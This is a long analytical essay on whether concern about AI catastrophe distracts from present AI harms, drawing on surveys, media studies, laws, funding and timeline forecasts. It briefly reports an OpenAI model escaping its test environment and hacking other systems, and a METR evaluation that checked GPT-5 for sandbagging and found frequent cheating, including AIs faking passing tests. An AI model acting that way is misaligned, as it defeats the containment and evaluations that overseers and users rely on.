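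A commenter on the same post pointed out that the finding doesn't settle the opposite claim, that attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi could test this, since one of their groups read only about present harms, but the regressions in their article cover only the effects of the catastrophe headlines.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March, asking before and after the talk how large the existential risk from AI was and how high a priority reducing it should be. Because the survey was about existential risk, it could not show whether concern for present harms changed.

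### Which warnings move people

Campaigners want to know which AI harms people respond to. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call everything important.

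Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They argue in the paper that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. The test measured which messages people preferred, so it doesn't show that either explanation is correct.

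Their campaigning makes the result less independent, but they believe existential risk is real and had no wish to belittle it. They hope that concern about jobs and children will build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This could fail if legislators respond with rules on chatbots for children and leave more capable systems unregulated.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower its score considerably, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Forced choices also don't measure the absolute level of concern. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% in their own five-country survey were concerned about its effect on jobs. People can therefore be about as likely to worry about loss of control as about jobs, yet find it a less compelling reason to sign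 a petition. Even the winning theme may not lead to action, because people in focus groups seldom saw their own job prospects as a political matter.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the messaging firm Engagious, suggests one way a present harm can make a distant one more believable. In July and August 2026, the firm played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The first-round script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

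Before the second round, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its isolated test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, and participants no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as implausible. Most had not heard of the incident before. The script that worked began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described the incident, and then possible catastrophes. Fallout had played a similar role in the 1950s campaign against nuclear weapons.

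Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds among voters generally, campaigners may not need to settle which risk people fear more before asking for rules that address both.

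## Attention, law and funding in AI since 2023

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers can keep both kinds of AI risk in mind, but newspapers have limited space and summits have limited time. The institutional form of the distraction hypothesis is that talk of catastrophe takes up news coverage, legislators' time and grant money that present harms would otherwise get, even if nobody's worries change.

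Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, criticised the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries' talks on AI rules. They argued that both had concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes while researchers were documenting discrimination, privacy violations and unfair working conditions. They called the result a "visibility gap".

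Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 types. Their review shows that officials had plenty of research on present harms to draw on. But the researchers did not measure how much attention officials gave each type, or how much they would have given it if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Grunewald's test

Grunewald (2023) seems to have been the first to look for data on this, and Swoboda and colleagues later relied on the analysis. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. Grunewald compared new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates, and grants in the months before and after spring 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI became a major news story, and also looked for parallels in environmentalism.

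For the searches, Grunewald had to separate the effect of extinction talk from the effect of ChatGPT, which made people more interested in everything to do with AI. In simplified form, the model was

interest in a topic = *b* × interest in extinction risk + *c* × interest in AI + other causes,

with everything measured in standard deviations. A negative *b* would be a sign of distraction. For copyright, *b* was −0.3, with a 95% interval of −0.44 to −0.10. For the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, it was +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49). For "AI ethics" it was −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02).

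Grunewald found no harm, with copyright as the one possible exception, but the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero. Of the 14 topics, people and organisations tested, two had clearly negative estimates, two had clearly positive ones, and ten had estimates indistinguishable from zero. Searches for both copyright and AI ethics rose by at least one standard deviation after spring 2023, so extinction talk at most slowed the growth of interest in them.

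The model is reliable only if none of the "other causes" also affected interest in extinction. Grunewald said this assumption was false and called the evidence weak. Searches for copyright are also a poor test, because most people who make them are not thinking about AI.

The other comparisons gave similar results. AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so this one may reflect decisions made before the extinction headlines.

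Follower counts and name searches may also overstate interest in the critics' subject. Reporters who covered the extinction statement often asked its critics for a reply, which could make the critics better known without giving their subject more coverage. Grunewald's data are evidence against a collapse of interest in present harms in 2023, but they can't rule out a moderate loss.

### Newspapers and opinion pages

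News warnings about both concrete and vague dangers from AI became more common after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 200 danger-related sentences about AI from before the release with 200 from after it. One of its two coders found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found a similar rise. Concrete harms such as AI-assisted fraud drove much of the increase, but vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by the first coder's count.

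News articles about AI have mentioned existential risks much less often than societal or legal ones. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify the harms described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% of the articles mentioned societal risks such as job loss and political deception, and 33% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and bias. Existential risks appeared in 7%, and environmental harm, which is already happening, appeared in 2%.

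These shares pool almost three years of articles, so they can't show whether coverage of bias fell when coverage of extinction rose. The researchers also could not retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, many of which were behind paywalls. Counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20.

A news outlet's politics may influence its coverage of AI risks more than how near or distant those risks are. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about its social, economic and environmental effects.

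Total news coverage of AI has also grown. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that about 10% of stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI, compared with about 2% for climate change. If stories about extinction displaced other coverage, that coverage was not necessarily about AI.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, published up to October 2023. They judged that 31 argued about short-term risk, 11 about long-term risk and 32 about neither. After ChatGPT's release, pieces on short-term risk increased most. Politicians wrote three pieces about short-term risks and none about long-term ones. Academics wrote most of the long-term pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

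One member of the team had co-written two of the 74 pieces, which her colleagues coded. The headline of one said that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, but the Swedish data do not support that claim. The politicians mostly wrote about AI without making risk, near or distant, their main argument.

### What American officials write about

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counted the risks mentioned in 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model scored whether each document only mentioned a risk or also described detailed measures against it.

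| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

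Near and distant risks appear at both ends of this list. Fraud gets far more attention than AI that escapes human control, but weapons and mass harm get more than discrimination. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write most about risks that fit an existing type of regulation, such as privacy or computer security, and least about those that are indirect or that nobody is clearly responsible for. That would explain why job quality and AI that escapes human control both rank near the bottom.

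The count leaves out general laws, such as those against discrimination, that apply to AI without mentioning it. It also gives one total for six years, so it can't show whether attention shifted from one risk to another.

American states have prioritised present harms more strongly. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examines the reports of 18 state committees on AI. Of these reports, 61% mentioned discrimination, about one in six mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than any of its risks, and 11 of the 18 had economic growth as one of their aims.

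### Laws for each horizon

Documents are cheap, so enacted laws are a better measure of priority. The table covers the main Western ones.

| Measure | On present harms | On catastrophic risks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Bias, fraud, privacy, job losses | Developers of the largest models had to report safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
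| EU AI Act, 2024 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Duties for the makers of the most powerful general models | High-risk duties postponed; model duties in effect since August 2025 |
| EU amendment, July 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people | Nothing major | Ban in effect since 2 December |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Websites must remove sexual images posted without consent, including deepfakes | None | In effect |
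| State laws on companion chatbots | Protection for children and people in crisis | None | Passed in 12 states |
| State laws on frontier models | Little | Published safety plans and incident reports | Passed in three states |

By a simple count of laws and bills, present harms have received more legislative attention than distant risks. The US Congress has passed a law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, but none on catastrophic risk. (*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) overlooks this act when it says that there was no binding federal AI legislation by early 2026.) State laws on companion chatbots already apply in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more states' laws start in 2027, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of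 Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do, and let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

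Counting laws gives each one equal weight. Depending on its strength, a law on the few companies that build the most powerful models could matter more than a dozen laws on chatbots or less than any one of them.

### Did measures for the two horizons rise and fall together?

In the United States, federal policy has mostly treated near and distant AI risks the same way. President Biden's executive order on AI covered both kinds of risk, and President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office. *Bounding the Black Box* describes the new policy as a shift from limiting risk to economic competitiveness. The Trump administration then backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have blocked laws on both chatbots and catastrophes. Congress rejected it. In December 2025 Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but six months later states were increasingly passing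 them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

California is the clearest example of attention to near and distant risks rising together. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, he said it could burden the state's companies and overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous. In autumn 2025 he signed a revised law on catastrophic risk and, about two weeks later, one on companion chatbots. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, two also have chatbot laws, compared with ten of the other 47. Three states are far too few to prove anything, but if legislators had to choose between near and distant risks, we would expect states with frontier AI laws to be less likely to have chatbot laws.

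Measures on present harms and on extinction risk have moved together, but this doesn't show that they helped each other. ChatGPT made legislators interested in AI of every sort, and a change of president removed rules of every sort. Both events would push the two kinds of measure in the same direction even if work on one took some time and effort from the other. The record can't rule out that present harms would have got stronger laws if nobody had raised the alarm about extinction.

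In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This fits the distraction hypothesis better, because the government explicitly dropped a present harm from the institute's work. However, the institute also set up a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images, so it did not simply exchange present risks for future ones.

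In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These duties are the Act's main protection against biased hiring and lending software. The duties for the most powerful models had already begun. But the European Commission justified the delay by the cost to business and the lack of finished technical standards. Industry had lobbied for the delay, while people worried about extinction had little to gain from it.

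### From Bletchley to Manchester

The best evidence for the institutional hypothesis comes from the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By Grunewald's count, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to belittle present harms, and that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them.

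This was a reasonable division of labour, since a country can regulate hiring software by itself but needs other countries' help to protect itself from an engineered pandemic. But it depended on governments dealing with the domestic risks themselves. Fourteen months later the United States had revoked its order, and Europe has since delayed its high-risk rules. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues were right that the summit's agenda had a visibility gap, but these later setbacks had other causes.

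International AI summits after 2023 soon gave less prominence to catastrophic risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris summit in February 2025 dropped "safety" from its title and concentrated on investment and adoption. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, which also included economic development and access to computing power.

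As catastrophic harms slipped down the agenda, present harms gained some space at the Paris and New Delhi summits, especially on inclusion and work, but investment, national advantage and access to the technology gained more. Commercial and geopolitical aims appear to have drawn more attention away from both kinds of harm than either kind drew from the other.

Control over AI returned to the agenda on 30 November 2026, when the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Most of these would help with both near and distant risks, because an incident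 register can record a biased welfare system as well as an escaped model. The compact is so far only a proposal. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so waiting for an international agreement could delay protection in Britain.

### Money

No organisation seems to publish a yearly total for either kind of work, so the available figures are mostly announcements of very different sorts.

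In November 2023 ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and the public interest. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years on subjects such as democracy, education, work and culture. That is about $100 million a year, much more than the grants of a few hundred thousand dollars that Grunewald listed, although the foundations might have spent some of it anyway.

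For work on catastrophic risk, the British government gave its new institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and its research agency ARIA later committed £59 million to a programme on mathematically guaranteed AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", but gave no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money.

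We can't add these figures up to find out which side gets more. They cover different periods, the British institute works on crime as well as catastrophe, and AI companies do not publish comparable accounts of what they spend on safety. The figures also leave out regulators' budgets and ordinary university research on bias and privacy. They show that funding for both sides grew after 2023. Most of it came from different donors, which makes direct competition less likely. If the Algorithmic Justice League had never existed, a civil rights foundation would probably not have funded research on runaway AI instead, and donors to that research would probably not otherwise have funded civil rights work.

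Political funding is more lopsided. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state AI rules and is backed by AI investors and executives, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports rules on both child safety and the most powerful models. Supporters of either kind of rule face the same well-funded opponent, which gives them a practical reason to cooperate.

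### What the public fears in 2026

In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Concern about nearer harms has also been high. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% were concerned that people would use it to cause political chaos.

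The similar figures don't show that people consider the dangers equally likely, because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give and the polls were a year apart and worded differently. But they give little sign that talk of extinction has distracted people from the threat to their jobs, or the reverse.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of Americans held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. People could answer "too fast" because they fear deepfakes, unemployment or human extinction. Their reasons may not matter much to a politician deciding whether to act, but they matter a great deal in deciding what a law should do.

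### Forecasts of near harms

Many of the AI harms described as "present" in 2023 were forecasts, and some of those forecasts have proved inaccurate. Critics of extinction talk often treat such harms as known and contrast them with speculation about the future.

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in 2018 that deepfakes could be used to swing elections and to humiliate people sexually. Six years later, the fear about elections was far more prominent. In January 2024, respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked misinformation first among the risks of the next two years, when countries with about half of the world's people were due to hold elections.

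Days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, somebody released a deepfake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote. In January 2024, phone calls with a deepfake of Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no evidence that any changed a result. They found no measurable effect on the American election either, though they said the data were too poor to be sure.

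The hazard was real but overestimated. Prevention may also explain part of the gap between the estimate and the outcome. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. However, anyone who was refused could have used other software, and simple edits and lies already worked well enough for most propagandists.

The warning about sexual deepfakes proved much more accurate. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it could locate online were non-consensual pornography. Since then, "nudification" apps have let schoolchildren make sexual images of their classmates. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group,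 extrapolated from a sample to estimate that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

Legislators were slow to act on sexual deepfakes. The first US federal law came in 2025 and Europe's ban on the apps that make them in December 2026, so for several years legislators missed warnings about a near risk. Concern about human extinction is a poor explanation for the delay, most of which came before 2023, when few politicians talked about extinction. The victims were mostly women and girls, and for years many officials treated the problem as pornography rather than abuse.

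Forecasts of job loss have a mixed record. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Job losses have come nowhere near that level, though Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do rather than how many people would be out of work.

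More recent warnings look less exaggerated. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), the losses came from people not being hired rather than from layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause. High interest rates and the end of a hiring boom could also explain some of the fall. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to judge.

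## Dividing AI safety effort between present and future harms

Funders and governments have to divide their effort between present and future harms before they know which forecasts will prove right. In principle, they should follow the marginal rule, which is to move effort to wherever one extra unit, such as a year of a researcher's time, would do more good, until it would do equal good in either area.

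### The marginal rule with numbers

The best way to divide AI safety effort between present and future harms depends on how quickly extra work on each becomes less useful. Cotton-Barratt (*Allocating risk mitigation across time*, 2015) argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. If so, going from 10 researchers to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200.

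Let *x* be the share of effort spent on near harms, and let *a* and *b* be the weights on near and distant work. Then

total good = *a* ln *x* + *b* ln(1 − *x*).

A little more near work adds good at the rate *a*/*x*, and a little more distant work at the rate *b*/(1 − *x*). The two are equal when

*x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, near harms should get 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the effort. Both rates are then 4 (1/0.25 and 3/0.75). At an even split they would be 2 and 6, so a unit moved from near to distant work would do three times as much good. The formula always gives each side some effort, but it is unreliable for very small shares because a logarithm makes the first small amount of effort infinitely valuable.

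The 25% applies to everyone's effort combined, so a single funder should look at what others already do. Suppose they spend 40 units on near harms and 60 on distant ones. Another unit adds 1/40 in near work and 3/60 in distant work, which is twice as much. A new funder should therefore support only distant work until total spending on it reaches 120 units. If others spent just 10 units on near harms, the same funder should start there instead, so two people who agree about the weights can still be right to work on different problems.

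### What goes into the weights

Each harm's weight combines its probability, its severity, and its tractability, meaning how much of the harm more work would prevent. Diminishing returns account separately for work already done.

Suppose a near harm is certain and causes 100 units of damage, while a distant one has a 10% chance of causing 3,000. If doubling the work on either would prevent 5% of its expected harm, the gains are 5 and 15 units, the 1 to 3 ratio used above. Changing only the probability of the distant harm changes the answer a great deal.

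| Chance of the distant harm | Gain from doubling distant work | Near share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 77% |
| 10% | 15 | 25% |
| 50% | 75 | 6% |

Tractability matters as much as probability. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% but doubling the work to prevent it would avert only 0.5% of the expected harm, the share of effort for present harms is again 77%. Someone who thinks catastrophe fairly likely but hard to prevent may therefore choose the same division as someone who thinks it improbable.

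### What past cases change

Past cases suggest adjusting these inputs. Near harms that are still forecasts should not get a probability of 100%, since only 58% of the publicised health alarms Mazur studied proved valid, and fears that deepfakes would swing elections were exaggerated. Severity should include damage that continues after people stop causing it, as with ozone depletion from CFCs.

The rule also assumes that people can shift effort between present and future harms. It therefore applies best to resources that both kinds of work need and nobody can quickly increase, such as specialists and officials' time.

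Quick checks on a warning are worth more than the formula implies. In the table, learning whether the chance is 1% or 10% would redirect half of all the effort. A few physicists worked out whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, whereas British officials emptied hospitals based on a casualty rate that better data had already contradicted.

### When to do the work

The value of a year's work can also depend on when it is done. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), pointed out that people see distant threats poorly. Early researchers may study the wrong danger, or solve a problem that others would have solved later anyway with better tools. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it could make specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later.

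Other work benefits from an early start. Discovering early that a field is heading in the wrong direction saves more effort, and a skill learned early is useful for longer. Recruitment can also compound as recruits bring in others, and Ord thought an early hour spent on it might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research must also happen in sequence, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. Ord concluded that people should concentrate on setting direction, building skills and recruiting people for the next decade and do most of the specific research later. In giving this advice, Ord assumed that AI would take 25 to 35 years to reach roughly human level.

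Cotton-Barratt added that nobody knows the date. If AI arrives late, many people will have had decades to prepare. If it arrives early, only people working now can help, and there will be few of them, so each does more good. The paper compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

value of preparing for early AI ÷ value of preparing for late AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of total work (late ÷ early).

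Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, and the product of their median answers was 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Preparing for early AI therefore came out about three times as valuable as preparing for later AI, even though they thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

A second model assumed that work today attracts more work later, so that both efforts keep growing exponentially. The result then depends only on the probabilities and the amount of past work, and it was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours preparing for late AI. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models' results. The inputs were guesses from at most eight people, and using everyone's lowest or highest answers in the first model produces results from 0.12 to 153. The models are more useful for identifying what to estimate than for providing answers.

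Present harms, like the risks from AI that arrives early, can only be prevented by people working now. Nobody working in 2040 can prevent a wrongful arrest in 2026. Present harms are also the easiest to see clearly. But delaying work on them usually means one more year of harm, whereas delaying preparation for a catastrophe could mean losing the only chance to prevent it.

### How quickly AI is improving

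How to divide the effort depends on how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would increase it tenfold to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

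The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a consistent error in the estimates of how long people need for the tasks could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

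A bigger doubt is whether success on METR's tests carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's scale with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also showed weak judgement in METR's tests. When they designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

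Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can also check whether an attempt to hack a system succeeded, but not whether a country is governed well. Distant risks that depend on hacking may therefore arrive well before those that depend on political judgement.

### Expert dates and forecasts that were too slow

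The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Respondents estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said 2047.

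2050 is 24 years away, hardly closer than the 25 to 35 years Ord assumed in 2014. But this milestone is very demanding, and an AI system could help someone build a weapon long before it could outperform most lawyers.

The same experts underestimated how quickly AI would progress in the near term. They expected METR's 80% time horizon, a stricter measure than the usual 50%, to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours.

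Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same error across 18 months of forecasts. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, and they did so slightly.

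These forecasting misses are a reason to expect AI capabilities sooner, but not to bring forward every predicted effect by the same amount. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected little change in national output or employment by now.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

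### Why short timelines narrow the gap

If a dangerous capability is five years away rather than thirty, much of Ord's case for waiting no longer applies. Researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, so they can better foresee what work will be useful. Efforts to grow the field also have less time to compound. If an hour spent recruiting grows by 20% a year, it becomes 237 hours of work after 30 years but only 2.5 hours after five.

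Laws aimed at present and future harms also start to overlap. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will begin in December 2027. A law proposed today that took as long would start in 2033. Legislators who want to protect job applicants from biased software will therefore be regulating much more capable systems by the time their rules apply, and legislators worried about those systems need to start work before they arrive.

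In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence can't settle when AI will transform the world, so people should spread their work over many possible dates rather than plan for one. If the milestone arrives this century, the experts' figures imply a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Cotton-Barratt warned that if a large campaign gives the impression that AI is certain to come soon, and it doesn't, people may not listen to the next warning.

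### Projects that serve both horizons

Some work reduces near and distant harm together, which changes the calculation. Suppose three projects cost the same. Project A cuts near harm by 10, B cuts distant harm by 12, and C cuts each by 7. If *w* is the weight on near harm and 1 − *w* the weight on distant harm, their values are

A = 10*w*, B = 12(1 − *w*), C = 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7.

C beats A when *w* is below 0.70 and beats B when *w* is above about 0.42. Between those weights, C is the best choice, even though it is not the best project for either horizon alone. With the earlier weights of 1 and 3, *w* is 0.25 and B wins by 9 to 7.

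C is also a good compromise. If two camps split the money evenly between A and B, and half the money buys half the benefit, near harm falls by 5 and distant harm by 6. Both camps would do better with C. But the overlap has to be large, because a joint project that cut each harm by only 5 would never be the best choice, however the two harms were weighted.

Nobody has measured such numbers for real policies, but four common proposals can be checked for whether they help at both horizons.

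Incident reporting probably comes closest to addressing both present and future harms. Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' confidential reports of near misses, which help to prevent both small accidents and large ones. A register of AI failures could do the same, but only if the legal definition of a reportable incident covers both kinds of harm. Under California's frontier law, for example, nobody would have to report a biased hiring system. A register also cannot warn of a catastrophe that has no smaller precursors.

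Evaluations, or tests of what a model can and will do, help with both present and future harms if they examine general behaviour. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 meant to assess the risk of catastrophic loss of control. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It found this unlikely but detected many instances of cheating. Cheating is already a problem for, say, a programmer whose AI fakes a passing test. By contrast, testing whether a model can help make a virus does not help someone whom software has wrongly refused a loan.

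Liability works better for near harms. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. That incentive fails for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters.

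Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, is aimed more at future harms. Its advocates hope to detect a model that hides its aims, which few other methods could do. It also has some uses against present harms. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues removed the internal features that led a program to guess people's professions from their gender. But an auditor can often find discrimination more easily by comparing how a system treats different groups.

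### Catastrophe first or documented harm first

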